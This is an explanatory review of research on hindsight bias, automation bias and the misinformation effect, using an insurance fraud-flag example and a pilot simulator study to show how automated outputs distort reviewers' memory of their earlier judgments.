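# How knowing an automated system's output biases human reviewers' later recall of the facts

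## What hindsight bias and automation bias are, and how recall is measured

Once people learn the answer to a question, they tend to remember their own earlier view as closer to that answer than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. They have studied it since the 1970s, mostly with true answers, such as election results or facts from an almanac. People who review cases now often learn another kind of answer, a system output, which is anything an automated system reports about a case, such as a score, flag, match, diagnosis or written draft.

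Suppose a reviewer at an insurance company reads a claim and puts the chance of fraud at 40%. The company's software then flags the claim as fraudulent. A month later, an auditor asks what she thought before she saw the flag, and she answers, in good faith, 55%. Her answer will mislead the auditor if he wants to know how much the software influenced her, because it makes her first estimate look closer to the flag than it was.

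In this example the reviewer is also the original decision-maker, but often they are different people. A supervisor who opens the file after the flag has no earlier judgment of her own to misremember, but she can still misjudge what the original decision-maker should have seen.

### Hindsight bias and its neighbours

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) defines the bias as the belief, once people know that something occurred, that it was easier to predict than it seemed beforehand. The paper divides the bias into three components. The reviewer's 55% is an example of the first, distorted memory ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability ("it had to happen") is a belief about the world, for instance that a claim with this history could only have been a fraud. Foreseeability ("I knew it would happen") is a belief about oneself, that one could have seen the event coming. Roese and Vohs arrange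 these components as levels, with memory at the bottom, but concede that the evidence for this arrangement was sparse.

The components of hindsight bias can move in opposite directions. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (2021) measured all three before and after people learned an outcome. Recall of earlier expectations shifted 7.2 points toward the outcome, while ratings of foreseeability fell by 12.6 points and ratings of inevitability by 8.5. Asking someone how foreseeable a fraud was is therefore a poor substitute for asking what she remembers.

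Outcome bias is judging a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) lists it among the many aliases of hindsight bias but notes that some authors separate the two. There is good reason to separate them, because outcome bias can occur without any error in memory. For example, a supervisor may correctly remember from the file that a reviewer put the chance of fraud at 40%, agree that this was sensible, and still unfairly mark her down because the claim turned out to be fraudulent.

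Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output when making a decision, instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) quotes the standard definition from earlier work on automation. That definition covers two kinds of error. The reviewer makes a commission error if she rejects an honest claim because the system flagged it, even though the receipts in the file check out. She makes an omission error if she pays a fraudulent claim because the system didn't flag it, even though the receipts show signs of tampering.

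In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) count following a wrong flag as automation bias only if evidence against the output was available to the person. They distinguish a weak form, in which she never consults that evidence, from a strong form, in which she knows of it and follows the system anyway. The distinction matters for recall because a reviewer who never opened the receipts has no memory of them to distort, so anything she later "remembers" about them must have come from somewhere else.

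People do not always defer to machines. Jovchevski and colleagues also describe algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount a system's advice after seeing it err, even when the system outperforms human judgment. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach ran a hiring task with 260 participants, some of whom received scores biased against certain applicants. About 60% of that group did not notice the bias when asked about it, yet the group as a whole changed more scores than participants who received unbiased ones. The study measured reliance and whether participants noticed the bias, but not memory. A reviewer who rejects a system's output can still have their recall biased by it. The reviewer might overrule the flag and pay the claim, yet still tell the auditor 55%.

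People can misremember the facts of a case as well as their own judgments. In the misinformation effect, a person's memory of an event shifts toward false details they encountered afterwards. Suppose the flag comes with a note wrongly stating that the date on the invoice was altered, and the reviewer later remembers seeing an altered date. This is partly a failure of source memory, the memory for where information came from, because she remembers the detail but forgets that she read it in the note. In visual hindsight bias, people see something in an image more readily, or believe that others could, because they know it is there.

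There is some dispute about how similar hindsight bias and the misinformation effect are. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias*, report a comparison that found more in common between the two than researchers had acknowledged, including a shared emphasis on reconstruction, the rebuilding of a forgotten judgment or event from what one now knows. Hell, Gigerenzer and colleagues (1988), in *Hindsight bias*, point to a difference. A person can remember being told that the Eiffel Tower is 300 metres high and also remember having guessed 250, without contradiction, whereas a false detail about a traffic accident contradicts what a witness saw. By that reasoning, a bare fraud flag is like the tower's height, since "the software flagged it" and "I said 40%" can both be true, while the note about the invoice is like the false detail about the accident.

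### Two ways to test for it

In the memory design, people make a judgment, learn the answer, and then try to recall their original judgment. Early researchers used it with forecasts of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. In *Age Differences in Processes Underlying Hindsight Bias*, Pohl, Bayen and colleagues (2018) asked 278 children and adults 48 questions with numerical answers, such as how many months an elephant is pregnant. After 25 minutes of unrelated tests, they asked participants to recall their answers. For a third of the questions, the experimenter first read out the correct answer. For another third, the correct answer also appeared on the questionnaire and on a screen. For the remaining third, participants did not receive the correct answer. The researchers told participants to ignore the correct answers and write down exactly what they had written before.

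Participants reproduced their first answer exactly on 49.8% of the questions for which they were not given the correct answer, and on 45.5% of those for which it was on display. Pohl and colleagues set these exact recollections aside when measuring shift, because an average over all responses mixes how often people forget with how far their recollections drift once they have forgotten. On their measure, where positive values mean movement toward the correct answer, the shift was 0.012 when the answer was not given, 0.188 when it was read aloud, and 0.276 when it was on display. If this pattern carries over to casework, an auditor should not question a reviewer while the flag is still on her screen.

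The questions without an answer serve as a control, which the design needs because memory fades whether or not people learn the answer. People who have forgotten a number guess at it again, and some of those guesses land nearer the answer by luck. Recall can also shift systematically. In *The Reiteration Effect in Hindsight Bias*, Hertwig, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1997) collected 16 sets of data in which people recalled their confidence in statements without ever hearing whether they were true. Recalled confidence was higher than original confidence in 13 of the sets, and the average rise across all 16 was 0.7 percentage points. They attribute this to repetition, since just seeing a statement again makes it more believable.

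The control can be a separate group of people or, as here, a separate set of questions. In the fraud example, it would be reviewers who judged similar claims, never saw a flag, and were asked the same question a month later. If they had also said 40% at first and later recalled saying 43%, then 3 of the reviewer's 15 points would not be due to the flag.

The method can also test how people remember their confidence. In Bernstein and Kumar, *Metacognitive hindsight bias*, people who had learned the answers remembered their confidence as a better guide to which of their answers were right than it had been. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (2026), 399 participants recalled how confident they had been before a task, and their recalled confidence had shifted toward their actual performance by about a third of a standard deviation. A reviewer may therefore misremember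 how sure she was as well as what she decided.

In the hypothetical design, people who already know the answer, and who made no earlier judgment, estimate what they or somebody else would have said without it. For example, one group of supervisors might read the claim file with the flag and estimate the probability that a colleague would have given without seeing the flag. A second group, needed for comparison, reads the file without the flag and gives its own probability. If the first group averages 58% and the second 40%, the effect is the 18-point gap.

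This shows how hard it is to set knowledge aside, as a court or disciplinary panel must. It does not show that anyone's memory changed, since nobody had an earlier judgment to remember. Results from one design therefore can't be used as a substitute for results from the other. Hertwig and colleagues note that the hypothetical effect is often larger than the memory effect. They suggest this is because some people in memory experiments simply remember what they said, which lowers the average.

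### The shift index

Hell and colleagues introduced a simple measure for the memory design:

shift index = (recalled judgment − first judgment) ÷ (answer − first judgment)

An index of 0 means accurate recall, and 1 means that the person remembers having given the answer they were shown. For the fraud reviewer, with the flag coded as 100%, the index is (55 − 40) ÷ (100 − 40) = 15/60, or 0.25, so her recalled estimate has moved a quarter of the way from her original estimate to the flag. In the original paper's example, someone guesses that a German banknote is 15 cm long, learns that it is 15.9 cm, and recalls having guessed 15.3 cm, which gives an index of one third.

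Actual results vary more than the examples. Hell and colleagues had 59 students answer 88 such questions and recall their answers a week later. The index was exactly zero in 35.1% of cases and above zero but no higher than 1 in 30.9%. People overshot the correct answer in 12.4% of cases and moved away from it in 18.4% (the index could not be computed for the rest). Drift toward the answer was therefore more than twice as common as drift away from it, but we can learn very little about a single reviewer from her index. Because the index is a ratio, it can also become very large when the first guess was nearly right or when someone misplaces a decimal point, an error that would produce a value above 150. Hell and colleagues used medians for this reason. *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias* (Kaida and Kaida, 2023) instead excluded values above 1 or below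 -1 from its main analysis, so averages from the two papers are not directly comparable.

The size of the effect depended heavily on how well people had fixed their first answer in memory. When the students wrote a few words of reasoning beside an estimate, the typical shift was 3%. Without reasons it was 12%, and in the worst combination of conditions it reached 22%. Hell and colleagues could not tell whether the reasons themselves helped or just the extra time spent on the question.

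Negative values can reflect a real effect rather than noise. In *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections* (2026), American voters were asked to recall predictions they had made before the presidential election. Harris voters remembered giving her better chances than they actually had, so their recall shifted away from the result.

With a system output, the index also depends on what number the researcher decides the output stands for. If the software had reported an 85% risk of fraud instead of a bare flag, the same 15-point drift would give 15/45, or 0.33. The index would differ only because the denominator had changed, since the reviewer's memory would be no worse.

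### Changing one's mind and misremembering it

The reviewer is right to become more suspicious after the flag. Suppose the software flags 90% of frauds and 20% of honest claims. Out of 100 claims like this one, each with a 40% chance of fraud, 40 are fraudulent and the software flags 36 of them. It also flags 12 of the 60 honest claims. Of the 48 flagged claims, 36 are fraudulent, so by Bayes' rule her belief should rise from 40% to 36/48, or 75%. The right answer is 75% if the auditor asks what she thinks now, but still 40% if he asks what she thought before the flag.

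Roese and Vohs likewise argue that knowledge gained in hindsight is useful when people apply it to current actions and future plans, but leads to error when they project it onto the past.

Much research on people and AI addresses only the first of these questions. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) measures how people revise their current beliefs after an AI recommendation, and 98.1% of the updates in its experiment either moved toward the recommendation or left the belief unchanged. Research on advice also has a measure that is calculated the same way as the shift index. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the "weight of advice" is the fraction of the distance from a first forecast to a recommendation that the revised forecast covers. It averaged 0.41 for advice from a personal AI and 0.44 for advice from a human expert. A weight of 0.41 may be sensible if the advice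 is good, but a shift index of 0.41 would mean that people had misreported their original judgments by that fraction, however good the advice.

Some philosophers argue that hindsight shifts can be reasonable. Kevin Dorst writes in *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* that people are usually unsure how probable they once thought something was. If they trust their own judgment, they should expect to have given higher probabilities to things that turned out true, so learning that something is true should raise their estimate of how probable they had thought it. Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, defends a related shift in how people assess the evidence. Nobody can be certain of having weighed the evidence correctly, and the outcome is a clue that they may have underestimated how strongly the evidence supported it. Gerken replied in *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight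 bias* (2024) that empirical researchers often recognise these principles already and use them in their explanations. A reader of *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* objected that giving a current estimate when asked for an earlier one is a plain error.

Dorst's point holds for a reviewer who has really forgotten her first figure, and we can calculate how large a shift it excuses. If her figures are well calibrated, a claim she rated at 30% had a 41% chance of being flagged, and one she rated at 50% had a 55% chance. If she remembers only that her figure was one of those two, and thinks them equally likely, the flag makes the higher one a little more likely. Her best estimate of her first figure then rises from 40% to about 41.5%, well short of a recalled figure of 55%. Even if she had almost no idea, and thought 10% and 70% equally likely, the same calculation would give only 53%. A modest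 shift can therefore be a reasonable guess about a forgotten number, but a large one usually needs another explanation. In either case, the recalled figure is wrong if the figure on file is 40%.

### Why an output is not an outcome

Outcome knowledge means knowing how a case actually turned out. The fraud flag does not provide this knowledge because it can be wrong. In the calculation above, 12 of the 48 flagged claims, or one in four, are honest.

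When an output is wrong, a shift in recall toward it can make a reviewer remember her first judgment as less accurate than it was. Suppose an investigation later clears the claimant. Measured against the flag, the reviewer's drift from 40% to 55% still gives an index of 0.25. Measured against the truth, which is now 0%, it gives 15 ÷ (0 − 40), or about −0.38. Ordinary hindsight experiments show the opposite effect, because the distortion moves people's remembered view toward the correct answer. After a wrong output, a reviewer who first judged the case carefully may forget how much she doubted the flag, and so leave a sound objection to the software out of her account of the case.

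There is reason to expect wrong outputs to affect memory much as true answers do. Hertwig and colleagues define hindsight bias by the feedback people receive, without specifying whether that feedback is correct. The bias seems to depend on whether people believe the information is relevant to the question. *Hindsight bias in the absence of outcome knowledge* (Kreis, Pachur and Groß, 2021) tested this with 292 people who estimated the populations of countries. Relevant feedback produced hindsight bias, even when it was indirect. Another group saw the same numbers as the people given direct feedback, but believed they were film budgets, and showed no bias. This suggests that a reviewer who trusts the software would be susceptible to the bias whether or not the output is right, while one who considers the software worthless might be fairly safe.

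Learning that an answer was false can undo hindsight bias. Hell and colleagues describe a 1981 experiment in which Hasher, Attig and Alba told participants that the "correct" information they had received was wrong, and participants could then recover their original judgments. The materials were general-knowledge statements, however, and Blank and colleagues caution that the method may work only in such artificial settings. It also requires someone to tell the reviewer about the error. If the company rejects a claim and the claimant never appeals, the reviewer may never learn that the flag was a mistake.

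## People who learned how events turned out: recalling their own forecasts and judging other people's

The first experiments on hindsight bias dealt with politics and history, but they are relevant to cases where an automated system flags something by mistake. Many participants held false beliefs about how events had turned out, and those beliefs shifted their judgments in the same direction as true ones did.

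### Remembering forecasts of Nixon's trips

In early 1972 President Nixon was preparing to visit China and, a few months later, the Soviet Union. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, gave Israeli students lists of 15 possible outcomes and asked how probable each one was. The outcomes included Nixon meeting Mao at least once and the Americans and Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme. After the trips, the researchers unexpectedly asked the students to fill in the questionnaire again with the same probabilities they had given before. If students could not remember a probability, they had to give the one they would have chosen on the eve of the trip. All the students then marked which events they believed had happened.

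Of the 116 students who completed both stages, about two-thirds moved more of their forecasts toward what they believed had happened than away from it when recalling them. About three-quarters of students showed this bias for events they thought had happened, compared with 57% for events they thought had not (50% would be chance). The bias also seemed to grow with time. For events that students thought had happened, 67% showed it when recalling their forecasts after two weeks, and 84% after three to six months.

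Those percentages count students and give no idea of how far their memories moved. Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted lines to the typical recalled figures:

recalled forecast = 54 + 0.37 × first forecast (events believed to have happened)

recalled forecast = 7 + 0.63 × first forecast (events believed not to have happened)

By these lines, a student who had given an event a 30% chance would typically remember giving it about 65% if she believed it had happened, and about 26% if she believed it had not. Ordinary forgetting can't explain that gap, because the original forecast was 30% in both cases.

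Guessing might explain part of it, though. The students often disagreed with one another, and with the press, about what had happened. A student who had just written down 70% for a minor event and didn't know whether it had happened may have guessed that it had. In that case, her forecast would have influenced her belief about the outcome, instead of the other way round.

Fischhoff and Beyth worried most about how the bias affects learning. By the students' own account, 10% of the events to which they had originally given no chance went on to happen. In their recalled forecasts, very few events that happened had a probability below 30%. Someone who gave an event 30% but remembers giving it 50% may decide to prepare in future for anything that seems 50% likely, and will be surprised again when an event that seemed 30% likely happens. A fraud reviewer could fail to learn in the same way. If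 the flag was right and she remembers already being fairly suspicious, she has less reason to change how she reads claims.

### Judging a case whose ending is known

Fischhoff avoided the problem of guessing by choosing at random which outcome people would believe. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, students read 150-word accounts of unfamiliar events, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. Some students read only the account, while others also read a sentence that presented one of four endings, such as a British victory or a stalemate, as the true one. Fischhoff used all four endings for every event, so three of every four groups given an ending were told a false one.

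In one set of results, students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Reading that the Gurkas had won, when in fact they lost, raised the estimated chance of a Gurka victory from 21% to 38%.

In this first experiment, students only had to say how probable each ending was given the account, and it can be reasonable to revise that figure after learning what happened. Fischhoff therefore ran two more experiments. In one, 80 students had to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. In the other, 94 students guessed how other students had answered, and most of the 94 knew an ending that those other students did not.

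| What students had to estimate | How often the reported ending gained probability | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| How probable each ending was | 24 of 24 comparisons | 10.8 points |
| What they would have said without knowing the ending | 13 of 16 comparisons | 9.2 points |
| What other students, who did not know it, had said | 14 of 16 comparisons | 8.7 points |

Telling people to disregard the ending hardly helped. Fischhoff found no statistically significant difference between the gain in the first experiment and the gain in either of the others.

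Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated the relevance of each fact in the account on a seven-point scale. The fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses scored 4.3 among students who did not know the ending, 5.8 among those who believed the British had won, and 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkas had. Students whom Fischhoff asked to disregard a British victory thought they would have seen the importance of this fact anyway. A supervisor who opens a claim after it has been flagged could make the same mistake about an odd date on an invoice. The date looks like an obvious warning sign to her, so she concludes that the reviewer should have seen it as one.

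Fischhoff's tables also allow a comparison between true and false information. When students estimated what they themselves would have said, true endings gained roughly 10 points and false endings roughly 9. When they guessed what other students had said, the gains were roughly 9 and 8. The gap was wider in the first experiment, where the four sets of results that Fischhoff printed in full show gains of 17 points for true endings and 12 for false ones. These comparisons are rough because only four endings were true, but false endings clearly had a substantial effect. This is some of the most useful early evidence on system outputs, because it suggests that a wrong flag can distort a supervisor's view of her colleague about as much as a right one, provided she believes it.

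None of Fischhoff's readers had judged the case before, so hindsight bias does not require an earlier judgment. The Nixon study supports this. Fischhoff and Beyth asked 64 students who had never made a forecast what they would have predicted before the trips, and compared their answers with the other students' typical forecasts. About two-thirds showed the bias, roughly the same share as among students who had made forecasts.

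### Guessing what other people saw

People make the same error with pictures. In *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias*, Wu, Shimojo and colleagues (2012) showed 97 people blurred photographs, half of which contained a human. The photographs gradually sharpened but never became fully clear, and the viewers estimated how likely each was to contain a human. Three groups of 20 evaluators then watched the same blurred photographs and estimated how many of the original viewers had reported a human. One group saw the clear photograph beforehand, another read whether a human was present, and the third had no help.

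Evaluators who had seen the clear photographs gave estimates 35 percentage points higher for pictures with humans than for pictures without, after adjusting for how many people had actually reported a human. The gap was 18 points for evaluators who had read a statement and 8 points for those with no help. The researchers paid up to $10 extra for accurate estimates, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. All the answers were true. The experiment tested visual hindsight bias about other people, not memory, because the evaluators had no earlier judgments to recall.

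A fraud flag is more like the written statement, while a system that draws a box around the suspicious part of a document is more like the clear photograph, because it shows the supervisor where to look. If the results carry over, she would overestimate what the reviewer should have spotted by more with the box than with the flag.

Wu and colleagues suspected that evaluators misjudged the task because they looked at the pictures differently from people without the answer. They tracked the eyes of new participants and found that, for pictures with humans, the bias was larger where the two groups had looked at different places. They then showed 34 evaluators moving dots that marked where people without the answer had looked. On pictures with humans, the average bias fell from 6.7 points to 3.2. It also fell from 7.9 to 6.3 among 37 evaluators who never saw the dots, and the difference between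 the two falls was not statistically significant. The dots made the estimates more accurate overall, but the paper's title overstates its evidence on bias.

### How large the effect is

Two large meta-analyses have estimated how much knowing the outcome changes people's judgments. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an average effect of r = 0.17 (a correlation, where 0 means no effect), which they described as small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found that judgments made with and without the answer differed by an average of 0.39 standard deviations (d = 0.39).

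If the groups are equal in size, a correlation of 0.17 converts to a d of about 0.35, so the two results are closer than they look. If judgments in both groups follow a bell curve, a d of 0.39 means that about 61% of the time, someone who knows that an event happened will rate it as more probable than someone who does not. Without bias, the figure would be 50%.

Both meta-analyses found larger effects with almanac questions, such as how long a river is. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects with real events and case histories. These are closer to what reviewers deal with, so the average may overstate the effect in casework.

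Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's own experiments have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in the FORRT research network's database of replications, lists three. In 2021, Chen and colleagues used 890 participants to repeat the experiment in which people had to ignore the outcome they had been told, and found an effect of d = 0.60. Two later studies, which also looked at symptoms of depression, did not find the bias. The pooled evidence is a better guide than any one of these studies, but the two failures are a reason not to expect the effect in every group of reviewers.

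Neither meta-analysis helps much in determining whether the memory design or the hypothetical design produces the larger effect. Guilbault and colleagues do not list a difference between the designs among their five main findings. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham instead emphasise people's familiarity with the task and the type of outcome information they receive.

The Nixon study used both designs on the same events, so they can be roughly compared. For events that students believed had happened, 74% of those who had made forecasts showed the bias, against 69% of those who had not. Hertwig and colleagues noted a larger bias in the hypothetical design, but that gap does not appear here, perhaps because Fischhoff and Beyth left unchanged answers out of their count. The two designs may well give similar results once people who remember correctly are excluded.

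Wu and colleagues also compared the designs by plotting their results for blurred photographs over the Nixon data. The two sets matched closely (R² = 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect fit), which suggests that in both designs the bias depends in a similar way on how probable something looked beforehand. The match does not show that the same mental process was at work, since the students, unlike the evaluators, had forecasts to forget.

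### How people rebuild a forgotten judgment

According to the most widely accepted account of the memory design, knowing the answer distorts recall mostly after a person has failed to remember her first judgment. Edgar Erdfelder and Axel Buchner turned this idea into a mathematical model in 1998, and *Explaining individual differences in cognitive processes underlying hindsight bias* (Coolin, Erdfelder and colleagues, 2014) describes and extends it.

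When the auditor asks the fraud reviewer for her first estimate, she begins by trying to retrieve it. If she succeeds, she says 40%, and the flag makes no difference. If she fails, she has to reconstruct the estimate from what she remembers of the claim and what she knows now. What she knows now includes the flag, so the rebuilt figure is likely to be too high. The model has 13 parameters, but four probabilities do most of the work:

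- *r*C is the chance that a person retrieves her first judgment when she has not learned the answer.
- *r*E is the chance that she retrieves it when she has.
- *b* is the chance that a reconstructed judgment is biased toward the answer.
- *c* is the chance that she gives the answer itself as her first judgment.

Researchers estimate these by counting how often a recalled figure matches the first one, matches the answer, or falls somewhere else, such as between the two. If *r*E is lower than *r*C, learning the answer has made the first judgment harder to retrieve, which psychologists call recollection bias. This bias is usually small. Coolin and colleagues cite a review of 34 experimental conditions in which people retrieved, on average, 3 percentage points fewer of their first judgments after learning the answer. The estimates ranged from 5 points more to 22 points fewer.

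An example with invented figures shows why reconstruction matters much more than interference with retrieval. If they never saw a flag, 50 of 100 reviewers would retrieve their first estimates. After seeing it, 47 do, and the other 53 have to reconstruct theirs. If 40% of the reconstructed estimates are biased, about 21 reviewers will report a figure that is too close to the flag. If the flag had not interfered with retrieval, 50 reviewers would have reconstructed their estimates and 20 of those estimates would have been biased, so the interference accounts for only about one of the 21.

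There are several theories of how reconstruction goes wrong. Fischhoff and Beyth suggested anchoring, which means starting from one value and adjusting too little. The reviewer might start from her current estimate of 75%, remember that she was less suspicious before the flag, and stop adjusting at 55%. She might instead judge the claim afresh, with knowledge that has changed since her first judgment.

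A third theory is that when a person who knows the answer searches her memory, she finds mostly facts that fit it. Bernstein and colleagues think this theory can explain an experiment by Yopchick and Kim, who described a fictional battle between the Hutu and the Tutsi and asked people how likely each side's victory would seem to someone who did not know the result. People who learned that the Hutu had won overestimated how likely this would seem, but only if they also had a relevant fact, such as the superior discipline of the Hutu troops. An irrelevant fact produced no bias. People who learned that the Tutsi had won despite the Hutu's discipline underestimated how likely that would seem. These people were judging a stranger's view rather than recalling their own, but the result suggests that a flag with a plausible reason attached could cause more hindsight bias than a flag without one.

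If reconstruction is the main source of the bias, people who forget more should show more bias. Research on age broadly supports this. Bernstein, Erdfelder and colleagues (2011), in *Hindsight Bias From 3 to 95 Years of Age*, tested 194 people and found the most bias in preschool children and older adults. The young children tended to give the correct answer as if it had been theirs, while the older adults tended to forget their original answer and reconstruct it too close to the correct one. *Age differences in hindsight bias*, a meta-analysis of nine studies with 734 people, likewise found that older adults remember fewer of their first judgments than younger adults do, and that the correct answer biases their reconstructions more.

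A heavy load on memory may have a similar effect in younger people. Kaida and Kaida had one group answer 20 questions and memorise the correct answers, while another group did the same with 50. Three and a half hours later, the group with 50 showed a larger shift on the 20 questions both groups had answered. That group also had more of its own guesses to remember, so we can't tell from this experiment which part of the load was responsible. A reviewer who handles dozens of similar claims a day also has many answers and many of their own judgments to remember.

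People can also forget the answer. Bernstein and colleagues describe experiments in which the bias was smaller a week after people learned the answer than immediately afterwards, and larger if they had received the answer three times instead of once. In the Nixon study, however, the bias grew with time, probably because the students forgot their forecasts faster than they forgot the news. Casework may be more like the Nixon study, because the reviewer sees the flag each time she opens the claim but gradually forgets her first estimate unless she wrote it down.

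### Whether the answer changes the memory itself

Fischhoff proposed instead that people who learn an answer immediately absorb it into everything else they know about the case, usually without noticing. By the time the auditor asks his question, the flag would already have changed how the reviewer remembers the claim. In a stronger version of this idea, the answer overwrites her first judgment, so she has no memory of it left to retrieve.

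Some evidence supports Fischhoff's view. His readers came to see different facts as important, and Wu and colleagues cite several studies in which warning people about the bias failed to reduce it. But the small size of recollection bias is evidence against the stronger version of his view. If answers regularly overwrote first judgments, people who learned the answers should retrieve far fewer of their first judgments, but they retrieve only 3 percentage points fewer. Even that loss does not prove overwriting, because the answer might just come to mind more easily than the first judgment.

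Other experiments cast doubt on the claim that absorbing an answer takes no effort. Bernstein and colleagues describe one in which people showed hindsight bias while rehearsing a two-digit number but not an eight-digit one. If absorbing the answer took no effort, the longer number should not have interfered with it. However, participants rehearsed the number both when they received the answer and when they tried to recall their own, so the extra effort could have affected either stage.

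In *I knew it all along* (Hasher, Attig and Alba, 1981), people could recover their first judgments after learning that the answers they had been given were false. This is the most direct evidence against overwriting, because if the answers had erased those judgments, discrediting the answers should not have brought them back. An earlier attempt to discredit the answers in the same paper failed, and people showed the usual hindsight bias.

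The two explanations are partly compatible. A flag might change how the reviewer remembers the invoice without changing her memory of her 40% estimate. If she later forgets the estimate, she will rebuild it from a distorted memory of the evidence. An auditor would then do better to ask about her estimate before she forgets it, or to look for a written record. Wu and colleagues mention a small study in which showing people their own notes from before the outcome reduced the bias.

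Most other remedies have not worked well. Guilbault and colleagues found that hindsight bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in studies that did not. Results are mixed for asking people to imagine how things might have turned out differently. Wu and colleagues count 18 questions on which researchers tried this, and bias was significantly lower on 10 and significantly higher on 2. This approach may increase bias when people find it hard to think of alternatives, because the difficulty makes the actual outcome seem inevitable.

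Discrediting the answer has worked more reliably. Wu and colleagues point out that this is of little use in law or medicine, where the event really happened and discrediting it would mean lying. But some system outputs are wrong, and an auditor can truthfully discredit a wrong flag before asking what the reviewer first thought. The first attempt by Hasher and colleagues shows that the reviewer has to be convinced, however. She will probably believe the company if it tells her that a software fault produced the flag, but if the claimant merely wins an appeal, she may suspect that the flag was right.

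In these experiments, people either took the answer to be correct or learned that it was wrong. A reviewer, however, usually knows that her software is mostly right but sometimes wrong. Kreis and colleagues compared numbers that people thought relevant with numbers they thought irrelevant, so we can't infer from their results how much bias to expect from a flag that a reviewer knows is wrong one time in four.

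### One bias or several

Fischhoff's readers estimated probabilities, the Nixon students recalled ones they had given earlier, and Wu's evaluators guessed what other people had seen. These tasks may not all measure the same underlying bias, although the meta-analyses combine many kinds of study into a single number. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' recall moved toward the outcome, but their ratings of how foreseeable and inevitable it had been both fell.

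The 91 participants listened to 16 stories about everyday life, imagined themselves in each situation, and said how well they expected it to turn out. They also rated statements such as "I know how the situation will turn out". They then heard the stories again, half with good endings and half with bad ones. They recalled their expectations and rated the same statements in the past tense.

Foreseeability ratings probably fell partly because many of the bad endings surprised people, who had mostly expected things to go well (their average expectation was 69 out of 100). Someone who expected a good ending and heard a bad one is right to disagree that she knew how it would turn out. Consistent with this, the ratings fell further after bad endings than after good ones. Yet the same people recalled their expectations as closer to the endings than they had been, so people can admit to being surprised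 and still misremember how confident they were.

Older adults' recall shifted more than younger adults' did, but the two groups' ratings of foreseeability and inevitability changed by similar amounts. This makes sense if recall depends on remembering an earlier expectation, while the ratings are new judgments. The study had no control stories without endings, so some of the shift in recall could be general drift. But drift in one direction should mostly cancel out, because half the endings were good and half were bad.

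Self-interest may make the components differ further. The paper cites a study in which workers who had lost their jobs showed less hindsight bias about the layoffs than colleagues who had kept theirs, and another in which people who lost money on an imaginary risky investment rated the loss as less foreseeable than they had beforehand. An original decision-maker has a reason to say that nobody could have seen a fraud coming, which a supervisor usually lacks. The two could disagree about how foreseeable the fraud was even if the decision-maker's memory of her first estimate had shifted toward the flag. The average effect of 0.39 standard deviations therefore can't be assumed to hold for each component.

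### The missing test with AI output

No published experiment appears to have asked people to judge a case, shown them an AI system's output, and then had them recall their first judgment. Nor does any study seem to have compared an AI output's effect on recall with that of the same answer from a person. The closest evidence comes from studies of answers that people believed, whether true or false. It gives good reason to expect that people who trust an AI output would recall their first judgment as closer to that output than it was, mainly if they have forgotten what they first thought.

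The experiment would not be hard to run. Reviewers could estimate the chance of fraud in a set of claims, see the software's flags on some of them, and recall all their estimates a few weeks later. The claims without flags would show how much recall drifts when reviewers see no flag. Some flags would have to be wrong, and researchers would need to vary how reliable reviewers thought the software was. Before the recall test, they could also tell some reviewers which flags were wrong, to see whether discrediting an output works as well as discrediting an almanac answer. Studies of how people take advice from AI often already record a first judgment and a revised one, so researchers would only need to ask participants later what their first judgment had been.

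## Pilots who remembered signs of an engine fire that were not there

A flight simulator study published in 1998 by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka, Susan Heers and Mark Burdick dealt with memory for evidence, rather than the judgments of probability in the experiments on Nixon's trips and the Gurkas. Commercial pilots received a false computer message that an engine was on fire. When they later explained why they had shut the engine down, they described warning signs that had not been there.

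The researchers set out to study automation bias, particularly omission and commission errors. The memory finding was a by-product, so the experiment lacks several comparisons that a memory study would have included.

### The false fire message

The pilots were used to "glass cockpits", in which screens replace most of the dials. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers programmed one of these displays, the engine indication and crew alerting system (EICAS), which alerts pilots to engine faults, to display a fire warning. The other instruments did not support the warning, and the pilots had reason to check them because their preparation for the flight included a reminder of five other indicators of an engine fire.

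Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, contrary to their own answers on a questionnaire afterwards. They answered that an EICAS message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Many of them may not have realised this, because they remembered having other signs to go on. In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier (2009) reports that pilots recalled several indicators that confirmed the fire and used them to justify the shutdown. She calls this "phantom memory". She does not say how many pilots did this, so her account is evidence that trained professionals can have phantom memories, but not of how often they do.

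An investigator who believed these pilots would think they had checked the message against independent evidence, when the message was their only evidence. Similarly, if an insurance reviewer rejects a claim because of a fraud flag and later falsely remembers that the receipts looked odd, an auditor could count her memory as a second reason to think the flag was right.

This differs from the usual misinformation effect because the pilots received only a message that there was a fire and supplied the false details themselves. A flag with no explanation could therefore distort a reviewer's memory of the evidence.

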